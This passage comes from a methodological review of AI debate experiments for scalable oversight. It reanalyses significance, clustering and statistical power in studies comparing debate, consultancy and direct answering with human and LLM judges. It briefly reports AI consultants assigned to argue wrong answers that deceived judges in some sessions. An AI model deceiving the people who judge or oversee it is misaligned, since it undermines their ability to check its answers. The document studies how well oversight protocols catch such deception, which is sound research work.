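The first compares the variance of verdicts within a story or question with the variance overall. If some stories were much easier than others, verdicts on the same story would be more alike, and the variance within stories would be clearly lower than the overall variance. In human debates it was 0.15 within stories and 0.13 overall, and in human consultancies 0.19 and 0.20. These figures suggest that there is no strong clustering, but they provide little evidence about weak clustering because there were only two or three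 sessions per story. A correlation of 0.1 between verdicts on the same story would be hard to detect in these figures, yet it could raise the p-value from 0.043 to about 0.055.

The second check is a mixed-effects logistic model that allows for each judge's general skill and relative skill in each condition. It estimates a typical judge's accuracy at about 86% in human debates and 75% in human consultancies, with a p-value of 0.0487. The model accounts for the possibility that better judges happened to see more debates, but the result is as close to the significance threshold as before. It does not account for differences between stories or questions.

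Khan and colleagues used a better design. They gave 21 judges the same 47 questions and rotated the protocols, so that each question appeared under every protocol with different judges. Each judge saw 11 or 12 questions per protocol, and each question had about five judges per protocol, so most of the variation in judge skill and question difficulty cancels when the protocols are compared. Each judgment also used a newly generated transcript, so the average does not depend on a few lucky or unlucky debates.

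Each protocol had a static version, in which the judge read a finished transcript, and an interactive version, in which the judge could question the experts between rounds. Debate beat consultancy in both, with p-values of 0.001 and 0.048. The paper gives these values in its results without naming the test or explaining how it handled repeated judgments by the same person. An ordinary two-sample test with about 238 sessions per protocol would produce them if the accuracy gaps were about 11 and 6.5 points. Those gaps average close to the 10 points that the error rates imply, so the test probably treated each judgment as independent.

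That matters more for the second result than for the first. Suppose the benefit of debate has a standard deviation of 15 points across questions, and a question's difficulty under one protocol has a correlation of 0.5 with its difficulty under the other. The p-values would then rise to about 0.003 and 0.08 for a claim about new questions. They would fall slightly for a claim about these 47 questions only, because the design removes the differences in difficulty.

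Other results in the paper suggest that the benefit extends to new questions. Before the final test, the same judges took part in smaller rounds with 16 or 32 new questions each. Debate was more accurate in all six rounds that included both protocols, as it was in the final test. If debate made no difference, the probability of seven results in the same direction would be 1.6%. This calculation holds however the sessions within a round are related. It does not extend to new judges, though, and Khan and colleagues had selected the 21 from 30 candidates for their agreement with other judges and the quality of their written explanations.

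When Khan and colleagues combined six judgments of the same question, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. If each judge had an 88% chance of being right on every question, a plain majority of six, with ties broken at random, would be right 98.6% of the time. The observed figures are not far below that, so most wrong verdicts on debates seem to be chance errors rather than the result of a few questions that every judge gets wrong. Because each judge read a different transcript, the data cannot show whether the chance variation comes from the judging or from the debates.

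In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people produced the 448 consultancy sessions, and 51 of them produced the 448 debate sessions. The paper includes regressions that allow for differences between participants, but its simpler comparisons do not. For instance, it reports that judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 abandoned a correct answer less often after debate than after consultancy, with a test statistic of −4.21. The ordinary test gives exactly this value if every session is treated as independent.

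The overall 10-point gap remains statistically significant after correcting for modest correlation between verdicts by the same person. A correlation of 0.05 would raise the p-value from 0.002 to 0.006, and a correlation of 0.2 would raise it to about 0.04. These corrections are probably too severe, because 51 people judged under both protocols, so some of the variation in their skill cancels out in the comparison.

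Two other p-values in the paper do not fit its counts. A figure caption gives p < 0.01 for a fall of 1.3 points after consultancy. In the reconstructed counts, 79 answers changed from wrong to right and 85 from right to wrong. McNemar's test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.64, so the caption's value may belong to a different comparison. For judges who were confident at the start, the paper gives p < 0.01 for 70.7% against 63.4%. An ordinary test would need about 550 such sessions per protocol to reach p < 0.01, and the experiment had only 448 sessions of all kinds.

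Carro and colleagues used each judge only once, but all their sessions covered the same ten topics. With about nine judges per topic, a correlation of 0.05 between judges on the same topic would increase the standard error by about 19%. With only ten topics, the 95% confidence interval should also use a multiplier of 2.26 instead of 1.96. With both corrections, an ordinary test would need a p-value below about 0.007 to justify a claim about new topics at the 5% level.

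There is some evidence that the topics made little difference. For a variant of debate described below, Carro and colleagues calculated an interval of 49% to 67% that allows for clustering by topic. The ordinary interval is slightly wider, at 48% to 69%. However, the clustered interval comes from a bootstrap with only ten clusters, and such intervals tend to be too narrow.

### Differences between the groups

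Even a correct standard error does not account for systematic differences between the judges who saw debates and those who saw consultancies. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the consultancy sessions came first. The researchers then chose 51 of the 68 participants for the debate sessions, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and more carefully selected, and either difference could explain part of the gap between debate and consultancy.

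Judges gave an initial answer before hearing any arguments, which allows a partial check on whether the selected judges already knew more about COVID-19. Initial accuracy was 63.2% in the debate sessions and 61.4% in the consultancy sessions, so they did not know much more. After subtracting initial accuracy, the gap between debate and consultancy is 8.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 16 and a p-value of 0.027 if sessions are independent. If sessions with the same participant have a correlation of 0.05, the p-value is about 0.055.

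However, the main concern is how well judges evaluate arguments, rather than how much they know at the start. Careful readers may be much better at this than others yet do no better on a first guess, so the initial answers don't measure the difference. Only random assignment or a balanced order would address this problem. Michael and colleagues had the opposite imbalance, with the more practised judges in consultancy, so practice is unlikely to explain why judges did better with debate in that experiment.

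Randomly assigning the consultant's side also left a small imbalance in the COVID-19 experiment. Judges with mainstream views faced a consultant who was wrong in 119 sessions and right in 108. Giving both cases equal weight raises these judges' accuracy after consultancy from 55.9% to 57.3%, which reduces debate's 15-point advantage in that group by more than a point. Across all judges, the imbalance made a difference of only about half a point. Khan and colleagues made this correction when they compared individual judges.

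### Gains from before to after

Carro and colleagues base their main conclusion on how much judges improved. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate (p = 0.028), and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a consultant, a change that was not significant. However, the two groups' final accuracies differed by only 8.9 points, with an interval of −6 to 24 and a p-value of about 0.25.

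Carro and colleagues used Holm's procedure to correct their reported p-values for multiple comparisons, both within and across protocols. Debate has the same corrected p-value, 0.028, as two methods of combining several judges' votes. Holm's procedure often produces such ties because it never gives a result a smaller corrected p-value than one with stronger evidence. The value may therefore come from one of the voting results, so readers cannot calculate debate's uncorrected p-value from it.

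Comparing the changes looks more favourable to debate, because the gain of 16.3 points after debate and the loss of 2.5 after consultancy differ by 18.8 points. The p-value for this difference depends on how many judges changed their answers in each direction, which can't be determined from the percentages. If 30% of judges had switched under each protocol, the p-value would be about 0.02. If a third had switched after debate and half after consultancy, it would be about 0.055.

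Even with the exact counts, there is a reason to distrust this comparison: the debate group started unusually low, at 41.3% accuracy. The other four conditions started between 50.5% and 52.0%, as expected when about half the participants hold a false belief about the topic. The debate group's initial accuracy was measured before the debate, so the low score was probably bad luck. If all 92 judges had ignored the debate and guessed again at random, their accuracy would have risen to 50% on average, a gain of almost 9 points. Their final accuracy of 57.6% is not significantly above 50% (p ≈ 0.18).

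The headline comparison leaves out relevant data from two other conditions, in which participants read a debate and answered alone before discussing the question with other people or with AI models. Their answers from before the discussion should be pooled with those of the main debate group. Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 participants rose from 48.5% before reading a debate to 58.6% after.

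This larger group scored 58.6%, clearly above 50% (uncorrected p-value of about 0.002), so debate probably did help these judges. Their score was 9.9 points higher than the 48.8% for consultancy, with an interval of −2 to 22 and a p-value of 0.11. Adding debate judges cannot narrow that interval much further, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 80 people who saw a consultancy.

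### Claims about when debate helps most

Besides reporting an average effect, several of the papers claim that debate works better with certain experts or judges. Supporting these claims requires comparing two effects, and the experiments are much too small for that.

Michael and colleagues argue that debate improves and consultancy gets worse as the experts become more skilled. Their evidence is that judges were 10.5 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the experts were human, but 2.1 points less accurate when the experts were GPT-4, which argued less well. The difference between these effects is 12.6 points, with an interval of −4 to 29 and a p-value of 0.13. The evidence for each part of the claim is weaker still. Judges were 6 points more accurate in debates between people than in debates between AI systems (p = 0.24), and 6 points less accurate in human consultancies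 than in AI ones (p = 0.32).

The consultancy results support this explanation. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judges 40% of the time, while dishonest AI consultants did so only 13% of the time. Judges were more accurate when the AI consultant was lying than when it was telling the truth. Consultancy should be less reliable when the consultants are better liars, so the AI consultants' weaker deception is a plausible reason for the null result with AI experts. But the true effect of debate may still have been the same with both kinds of expert. The interval for the AI result, −15 to +10 points, includes a benefit almost as large as the one with human experts.

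The COVID-19 experiment found that debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among judges with mainstream views and by 4.7 points among sceptics. Only the first result was significant. The benefit was larger for mainstream judges in this sample, as the paper reports, but the 10.4-point difference between the groups has a p-value of about 0.10, or 0.13 in the paper's own regression, which allows for differences between participants. If anything, the experiment is better evidence that debate helps people in general than that it helps one group more than the other.

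Carro and colleagues tested whether the benefit carries over to related questions. They had 89 people read a debate on one subtopic, then answer a question about another subtopic of the same topic. These people were 58.4% accurate, compared with 57.6% for people who answered the question that had been debated. The interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 points. Carro and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that the effect transfers, but the interval is also consistent with no benefit on the new question, because the main debate group scored only about 8 points above chance. The 58.4% is not significantly above chance, even before any correction.

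The transfer group's final accuracy is nearly identical to the main debate group's, but only one of the two counts as a significant improvement. This is because Carro and colleagues compared the main group with its own low starting score and the transfer group with 50%.

### Debate against no help

When the judge cannot see the source text, the evidence that debate is better than no help is much stronger than the evidence that it is better than consultancy. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, and judges' final accuracy was 84%.

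Khan and colleagues measured the baseline directly by having judges answer 24 questions without a transcript. The judges were right in 60% of 480 judgments, compared with 88% after a debate. The debates used different questions, so part of the 28-point gap could reflect differences in difficulty. Even if baseline accuracy varied between questions with a standard deviation of 25 points, the interval for the gap would be about 16 to 40 points.

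In two experiments published in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues used the same kind of reading questions, with one or two turns of argument written by people, and found no significant benefit. Michael and colleagues explain that the judges could read the story for 90 seconds, could not question the debaters, and saw at most one rebuttal. Judges who have skimmed the story have less to learn from a debate, so these results do not contradict the large gains among judges who saw only quotations.

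The size of the benefit these null results exclude depends on the number of judgments. If accuracy is around 70% and judgments are independent, an experiment needs about 160 judgments per condition for an interval of ±10 points, and about 645 for ±5 points. With fewer than 160 per condition, a null result would be weak evidence against a 10-point benefit. Clustering by judge or story would increase both numbers. The two experiments are better evidence about a particular format, in which debaters have little need to defend their claims, than about debate in general.

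Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report a more recent null result in *Confirmation bias*. They asked 192 people four difficult questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. All participants could question a language model they knew was usually right, and half first read the model's arguments for both answers, which is close to a one-turn debate followed by a conversation. Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them.

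The reported intervals for the two groups imply an interval of about −2 to +10 points for the difference. This excludes a large benefit, but a gain of 5 or even 9 points remains possible. Recchia and colleagues did their power analysis for a different question, whether people with the model's help would be more accurate than the model alone. They expected 85% power to detect a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations. A comparison between two groups of 96 people would detect an effect of that size only about 28% of the time.

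In the planned comparison, the participants did worse than the model (71% against 75%). The gap was significant for participants who had not read the two arguments (p = 0.003) but not for those who had (p = 0.37). As with the mainstream and sceptical judges, this difference in significance does not show that the arguments helped.

In an unplanned exploratory analysis, the arguments improved accuracy on the questions that the model got wrong (p < 0.001). This fits the idea that hearing both sides protects people from a model's confident mistakes. Even if the effect is real, the overall benefit would be small because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. The benefit would be larger with a less accurate model.

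### How large an effect the experiments could detect

Weighting the five comparisons in the first table by their precision gives an average advantage of about 9 points for debate over consultancy, which is a better estimate than any single experiment provides. The 95% interval is about 5 to 13 points, with every standard error increased by a quarter as a rough allowance for clustering. The average includes the null result with AI experts, which lowers it by less than a point.

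This average should be treated with caution because two of the experiments used similar questions from the same set of science-fiction stories, and the largest contribution comes from 21 selected judges. The debate judges in the COVID-19 experiment were also selected. Researchers may be less likely to publish experiments in which debate fails, which would make the average too high. The 9 points apply only to consultants who are wrong about half the time.

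Power analysis played little part in planning these comparisons. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 participants, but that calculation was for testing an interaction between protocol and prior belief across ten groups of 20. With 40 people per protocol, the minimum detectable difference between debate and consultancy would have been about 31 points. They recruited 507 people, which reduced the minimum to 21 points for the main comparison.

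The final table gives the effect of debate relative to consultancy in each experiment, except in the last row, which compares reading arguments for both answers with not reading them. All figures are in percentage points and reconstructed from reported results. The intervals and minimum detectable effects (at 80% power) for Recchia and colleagues follow from the intervals they report. The others treat sessions as independent, so they are probably somewhat too small where judges or questions repeat.

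| Experiment | Design | Effect | 95% interval | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | 250 sessions, 19 participants | 10.5 | 0 to 21 | 15 |
| Michael and colleagues, AI experts | 163 sessions, same pool of participants | −2.1 | −15 to 10 | 18 |
| Khan and colleagues | 953 sessions, 21 judges, 47 questions | 9.8 | 5 to 15 | 7 |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 896 sessions, 68 judges, 51 of whom also judged debates | 10.0 | 4 to 16 | 9 |
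| Carro and colleagues, main debate group | 172 people, one session each, 10 topics | 8.9 | −6 to 24 | 21 |
| Carro and colleagues, everyone who read a debate on their question | 404 people, one session each, 10 topics | 9.9 | −2 to 22 | 17 |
| Recchia and colleagues | 192 people, four questions each | 4 | −2 to 10 | 8 |

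## What published experiments with LLM judges can support

LLM judges cost so little that researchers can test them on hundreds of items, which would be too expensive in most experiments with human judges. Published results give strong evidence that debate beats consultancy when the consultant must argue for an assigned answer. The evidence that debate beats direct answering is much weaker and varies with the judge and even the wording of the judge's instructions.

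### A 22-point gap on reading questions

Khan and colleagues report that LLM judges were right 76% of the time after debates and 54% after consultancies. The judge ran at temperature 0 and read each debate twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time.

These figures probably come from 400 questions, though the paper leaves some doubt. According to an appendix, the main comparison used the 47 questions from the human experiment, and a repeat used 400. The text also gives accuracy as 75.6% for debate and 92.5% for a judge who can read the story. With two verdicts per question, these percentages match 605 and 740 correct verdicts out of 800, but no whole number out of 94 matches either.

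The next table shows how the 22-point gap holds up under increasingly pessimistic assumptions.

| Assumption | Standard error and p, 400 items | Standard error and p, 47 items |
|---|---|---|
| Variances from the earlier worked example, one verdict per protocol | 2.3 points, below 0.001 | 6.8 points, 0.001 |
| Verdicts under the two protocols are unrelated | 3.3 points, below 0.001 | 9.6 points, 0.02 |
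| The protocols succeed on different items as often as possible | 4.0 points, below 0.001 | 11.8 points, 0.06 |
| The same, and all questions about a story give the same result | 9.0 points, 0.015 | Does not apply |

The third assumption is the worst case mathematically possible for independent items. With accuracies of 76% and 54%, at most 46% of items can favour debate and at most 24% can favour consultancy. The fourth assumption is more extreme. Khan and colleagues allowed up to five questions per story in the larger set, so its 400 questions could amount to as few as 80 independent ones, but the gap would still be significant. With 47 questions, each about a different story, the gap would be significant under ordinary assumptions but not under the worst ones.

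Khan and colleagues report standard errors of the mean but don't explain how they handled the two verdicts on each debate. If they treated all 800 verdicts as independent, the standard error for debate would be 1.5 points. If they averaged each pair first, it would be between 1.5 and 2.1 points, depending on how often the two verdicts agreed. The published error bars could therefore be too short by a factor of up to 1.4, which is far too little to cast doubt on a 22-point gap.

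In the test with 400 questions, debate also beat consultancy for every other judge that lacked the story. These results are weaker confirmation than they may appear, because all the judges read the same transcripts, so a lucky set of debates would have helped every judge.

The measured advantage of debate over consultancy can change by more than 4 points depending on whether researchers use a single verdict or a majority vote. When GPT-4-Turbo judged each debate three times at temperature 0.8, taking the majority verdict raised its accuracy by 4 points. Majority voting on consultancies lowered accuracy by up to half a point.

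Khan and colleagues also found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. They compared 20 debaters, but these were versions of only four language models, and the choice of model affected persuasiveness most. The trend is therefore based on closer to four independent observations than 20. Kenton and colleagues later tested five debaters, versions of four models, on a wider range of tasks and found that persuasiveness had a smaller and less consistent effect on accuracy.

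### Two ways of swapping the order

Khan and colleagues wrote their debate prompts so that the debaters never mentioned their position or their opponent's name. This let them swap the two sides of a finished debate and show it to the judge again. Kenton and colleagues instead generated a new debate for the opposite order.

Khan and colleagues ran their judge at temperature 0, so a verdict that changed when the order was swapped was almost certainly a reaction to the order, and they measured position bias nearly on its own. GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% confident in both of its conflicting verdicts, so high confidence does not rule out the bias. Kenton and colleagues used a new debate for the second order, so a changed verdict could have been caused by the order, the new debate or judge noise.

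Generating a new debate for each verdict averages over chance variation in the transcripts as well as in the judging. If transcript variance is 0.04, as in the earlier example, then with two verdicts per protocol the variance of a per-item difference is 0.16 when both verdicts concern the same transcript and 0.14 when each concerns a new one. This small gain in precision requires twice as many debates as well as twice as many verdicts.

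The two teams give opposite advice on whether to run both answer orders, and a footnote in Kenton and colleagues' paper helps explain why. When Khan and colleagues used only one order, they always listed the correct answer first, so they needed the second order to cancel position bias. Kenton and colleagues assigned the order at random, which already keeps the bias out of the average. When they added the second order, they also used a second debate, and the variance fell only slightly. Swapping the answers within the same debate would probably have lowered it even less, which supports their view that randomizing was enough for their judges.

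### Nine tasks with 128 items each

Kenton and colleagues sorted their nine tasks into three groups. Three were reading tasks, with 384 items in total, in which only the experts saw the source text. Five were "closed" tasks such as mathematics and logic, with 640 items in total and no hidden text. The ninth task had 128 questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the expert, and up to four models of different strength served as judges.

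The statistical methods are sound for claims about new items from these datasets. Kenton and colleagues averaged the verdicts for the two answer orders before calculating confidence intervals, so each question counted once. They compared protocols with a paired permutation test, the sign-flip test described earlier.

They report that debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. This consistency is evidence that debate would also do better on new tasks, not only on new items from the same tasks. If the protocols were equally good and the tasks were independent, one protocol would win all nine 0.4% of the time. Two of the tasks came from the same dataset, GPQA, and counting them as one raises the figure to 0.8%.

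The evidence is less clear for the image task alone. According to the main text, consultancy was significantly worse than the other protocols, but according to an appendix, the difference between debate and consultancy did not have a low p-value. These two statements cannot describe the same test. With 128 items, only a difference of about 10 points or more was likely to reach significance.

Against direct answering, debate clearly helped on the reading tasks for every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. This is the same kind of advantage that human judges get when debaters can quote a story they have not read. On the closed tasks, the results depended on the judge:

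| Judge | Tasks | Debate compared with direct answering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Closed | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Closed | Better, p = 0.037 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Closed | Not significant, p = 0.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | Worse |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Images | Not significant, p = 0.11 |

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as strong as the debaters. They conclude that debate gave GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro at most a small benefit.

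The p-values give a rough estimate of the effect sizes. In the earlier calculations, the variance of a per-item difference was 0.14 for the pilot judge with two transcripts judged once each, and about 0.31 for a single verdict at 65% accuracy. If the true variance is in this range, a p-value of 0.037 with 640 items corresponds to a difference of 3 to 5 points, and a p-value of 0.1 corresponds to 2 to 4 points. The effects for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro may therefore have been nearly the same size, even though only one was significant. The image task had only 128 items, so its non-significant difference was probably larger than both, at 5 to 8 points.

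The result for GPT-3.5 is also fragile. It would not be significant under Holm's procedure across the four judges, because Gemini 1.0 Pro has a larger p-value and the threshold for GPT-3.5's p-value of 0.037 would therefore be at most 0.025. For a claim about closed tasks in general, five tasks are too few for a clustered sign-flip test to reach the 5% level.

### What the ablations could have detected

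In ablations, which change one part of a setup to see whether it matters, Kenton and colleagues found no significant or consistent benefit from using three rounds instead of one, choosing the best of four arguments at each step, or giving the judge six worked examples. Letting the debaters speak in turn instead of simultaneously also made no significant difference. Asking the judge to reason before answering either made no clear difference or reduced accuracy.

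The table shows the smallest effects that such comparisons would detect with 80% power, assuming two verdicts per item under each setting. The third column is a best case, in which the transcripts stay the same, the change helps every item equally and judge noise is the only source of error. The other two columns use the variances of 0.14 and 0.31.

| Items | Tasks covered | Best case | Variance 0.14 | Variance 0.31 |
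|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | One task, or images | 6.1 points | 9.3 points | 13.8 points |
| 384 | Reading tasks | 3.5 points | 5.3 points | 8.0 points |
| 640 | Closed tasks | 2.7 points | 4.1 points | 6.2 points |

The experiments could easily have missed a 3-point effect in any group of tasks, and might have missed even an 8-point effect on a single task. The results are evidence that none of these changes has a large effect on a judge's accuracy, but they don't show that the changes are irrelevant, especially when debate itself improves accuracy over direct answering by only a few points.

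Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo judge gained about 6 points on reading questions when its prompt included a few worked examples. Kenton and colleagues' null result is compatible with that gain, because an experiment with 128 questions of the same kind would detect a 6-point gain only 23% to 44% of the time at the variances above. Gemma 7B also failed to answer at all on three tasks when the prompt included worked examples, probably because the text was too long for it. That failure lowers its score but is not evidence of how well it judges arguments.

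Some of the paper's most interesting findings come from much smaller groups of items. In open debate, one expert argues for the answer it believes and a second expert argues against it. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were much better at rejecting the first expert's wrong answers in open debate than in open consultancy, where the expert has no opponent. The first expert was wrong on 12% of reading questions, 16% of closed questions and 29% of image questions, or about 46, 102 and 37 items. At these sizes, the minimum detectable effect is 10 to 15 points for closed questions and 15 to 26 points for reading and image questions. The reported differences are large, so their direction may well be right, but the estimates of their size are imprecise.

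### Debate for reward labels

Elasky and colleagues tested a form of debate meant for training. A proposer writes and defends an answer, a critic decides whether to agree, and the judge labels the answer correct or incorrect. The baseline is open consultancy, which leaves out the critic. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. The table gives the advantage of debate in macro-F1 points. The minimum detectable effects are calculated from the published intervals.

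| Expert and judge | Items | Debate minus consultancy | 95% interval | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 976 problems | 14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Up to 120 puzzles | 14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Up to 120 puzzles | 15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 976 problems | 1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 | 3.3 |
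| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Up to 976 problems | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 | 4.6 |

The three large effects remain significant after Holm's correction. The puzzle experiments were only just big enough to detect effects of this size reliably, so their estimates may be somewhat high. The difference between the pairings is also real, at least on programming, where the effect for the larger Qwen pair exceeds that for gpt-oss by 12.6 points (standard error about 2.2).

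But these intervals cover only chance in the selection of items and in the verdicts that one judge gave under one prompt. Elasky and colleagues reran the judging step on the first pairing's transcripts with a stronger judge, and with simpler instructions that no longer told the judge to distrust the proposer or to work through an example. The advantage of debate changed as follows:

| Judge | Original instructions | Simpler instructions |
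|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 7.3 (4.5 to 10.3) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 3.3 (0.8 to 5.8) | 1.9 (−0.5 to 4.4) |

With the smaller judge, simplifying the instructions moved the estimate outside its original 95% interval. Nearly all the change came from consultancy, whose score ranged from 69% to 82% across the four cells, while debate stayed between 83% and 85%. A critic has more room to help when the judge is weak and the instructions are unhelpful. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more robust estimate. Results with the stronger judge show that even this estimate depends on the judge, an example of the judge-by-protocol variance discussed earlier.

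Elasky and colleagues suggest that two conditions explain why three of the five pairings showed large effects and the other two did not. The critic must be better than the judge at recognizing correct answers, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Both conditions held in the three pairings with large effects and failed in the other two. Five pairings are too few to establish this explanation, because a measure unrelated to the benefit of debate would still rank the three successful pairings above the other two one time in ten. They also tried other measures that did not fit the results, such as the gap between a model's ability to solve problems and its ability to check solutions, and testing several measures makes it more likely that one will fit by chance. They acknowledge the small number of pairings and call their explanation a hypothesis.

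The experiment also produced informative null results. For the larger Qwen pair, using two independent consultants instead of one raised the consultancy score by only 2.1 points, with an interval of −1.5 to 5.6. The upper end is well below the 14-point benefit of debate under the original instructions, so extra text from another advocate cannot account for that benefit. Removing the rebuttals after the critic's opening statement made no detectable difference either. In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94% to 99% of items. With 976 items and 6% of verdicts changing, a 2-point change in accuracy would have been close to detectable, whereas with 120 items the change would have to be about 6 points.

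### Verdicts that the software cannot read

A change of protocol or prompt can make unreadable verdicts more common. When Elasky and colleagues gave their judge, gpt-oss-20B, simpler instructions, the share of readable verdicts on debates fell from over 99% to 87%, and the score for debate fell by 5.5 points. They suspect at least part of the drop in score came from formatting, because the deleted instructions had also helped the judge structure its output.

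How much unreadable verdicts distort the results depends on how the software treats them. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of its readable verdicts under both direct answering and debate, but 1% of its verdicts are unreadable under direct answering and 13% under debate.

| Treatment of unreadable verdicts | Direct answering | Debate | Apparent effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0 |
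| Counted as wrong | 79.2% | 69.6% | −9.6 points |
| Recorded as the first answer, correct answer first half the time | 79.7% | 76.1% | −3.6 points |
| Recorded as the first answer, correct answer always first | 80.2% | 82.6% | +2.4 points |

The most dangerous case is software that records a default answer when it can't read the judge's verdict, because the output then looks complete. In reward labelling, a default of "incorrect" would make the judge seem more sceptical whenever a longer transcript disrupted its formatting. A reader could mistake this for the main benefit Elasky and colleagues found, that judges endorsed fewer wrong answers.

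Leaving out unreadable verdicts is only safe if they are rare or unrelated to difficulty. Hard questions may produce longer reasoning and more formatting failures, in which case dropping the failures makes the judge look better than it is. Elasky and colleagues excluded fewer than 5% of questions and compared protocols only on questions with valid results for all of them, which keeps the comparison fair for the remaining questions. A team can check how much the excluded questions matter by counting them all in favour of one protocol and then all in favour of the other.

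### Thousands of decisions about 100 questions

Carro and colleagues ran more than 40 experiments with LLM judges and collected over 75,000 decisions. These decisions all concern the same 100 subtopics, ten from each of ten topics, or about 750 decisions per subtopic.

The 75,000 decisions can measure the judges' accuracy on these subtopics very precisely, but they add little evidence about accuracy on new questions. If half of the decisions came from each of two protocols, with accuracy near 80%, and all were independent, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of 0.3 points. With the item and transcript variance from the worked example, 100 subtopics give a standard error of at least 3.2 points, however many decisions the judges make. A correlation of 0.1 between subtopics in the same topic would raise that minimum to 4.4 points, about 15 times the standard error under independence.

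Carro and colleagues describe the LLM results as mixed and give two judges as examples. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% before reading a debate to 90.40% afterwards (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = 0.068). Each of the 100 debates appeared in two orders, making 200 in total. The likely counts, inferred from these percentages, are 168 and 179 correct verdicts out of 198 for GPT-5.2, and 162 and 150 out of 190 (or 81 and 75 out of 95) for Claude.

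Two verdicts on the same debate presented in different orders are not independent. If the two verdicts always changed together, the p-values would rise to about 0.15 and 0.20. If the correct total for Claude is 190, ten results are also missing, which could move Claude's 6-point fall by up to 5 points in either direction.

The number of experiments is another reason for caution. Even if debate had no effect, about two of 40 independent tests would be significant at the 5% level. A p-value of 0.044 would be much stronger evidence if it were already corrected for all the tests. But it may well be uncorrected, because an uncorrected value would imply that roughly 25 to 30 of GPT-5.2's verdicts changed, which is plausible for a noisy judge.

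The contrast between the two judges is stronger evidence than either result alone. Their effects differ by 11.9 points, with a p-value of about 0.007 if all verdicts are independent and 0.06 if the two orders always change together. But Carro and colleagues tested at least eight judge models and use these two as examples of opposite results. The largest contrast among many judges will look impressive even when much of it is due to chance. Averaged over the two judges, the effect of debate is almost exactly zero.

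### Items chosen because the experts disagree

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* proposes a protocol in which the experts may change their answers as they work through their disagreement. On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this protocol and 49.2% with debate.

The comparison covers only questions on which the experts first gave different answers and one of them was right. This suits a study of disagreement but greatly reduces the sample. If exactly one expert is right on 20% of questions, a 500-question test yields 100 items. If verdicts under the two protocols are unrelated, a gap of 12.9 points needs about 112 items to be significant and about 229 for 80% power. Each pair of experts also disagrees about a different set of questions, so a comparison between pairs mixes the effect of the protocol with differences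 in difficulty.

An accuracy of 49.2% is about what a judge would get by picking an expert at random. Debate seems to have given these judges almost no usable information, which makes it an easy baseline to beat. The new protocol can also raise accuracy without the judge getting better at evaluating arguments, because if both experts settle on the right answer, the judge only has to accept it. The paper's theory predicts that accuracy will then depend mainly on the experts.

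The advantage over debate also varied widely across conditions. With one pair of experts, it averaged about zero across three levels of judge ability, so the other conditions must account for most of the 12.9-point average. The largest gain in any condition was 27.5 points, which is probably too high because it is the highest of several noisy estimates.

### The designs side by side

The last table covers the comparisons between debate and consultancy. The minimum detectable effects for Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues assume independent items and a variance between 0.14 and 0.31. Those for Elasky and colleagues come from their published intervals and are in macro-F1 points.

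| Experiment | Items | Debates per item | Verdicts per debate | Judge temperature | Test | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 400, or possibly 47 | 1 | 2, one in each order | 0 | Not named; standard errors only | 5 to 8 points, or 15 to 23 with 47 items |
| Kenton and colleagues, reading | 384 | 2 in most experiments | 1 | Model default, no number given | Sign-flip permutation | 5 to 8 points |
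| Kenton and colleagues, closed tasks | 640 | 2 in most experiments | 1 | Model default, no number given | Sign-flip permutation | 4 to 6 points |
| Kenton and colleagues, images | 128 | 2 in most experiments | 1 | Model default, no number given | Sign-flip permutation | 9 to 14 points |
| Elasky and colleagues, programming | Up to 976 | 1 | 1 | Same for all protocols | Paired bootstrap | 3 to 5 points |
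| Elasky and colleagues, puzzles | Up to 120 | 1 | 1 | Same for all protocols | Paired bootstrap | 12 to 14 points |
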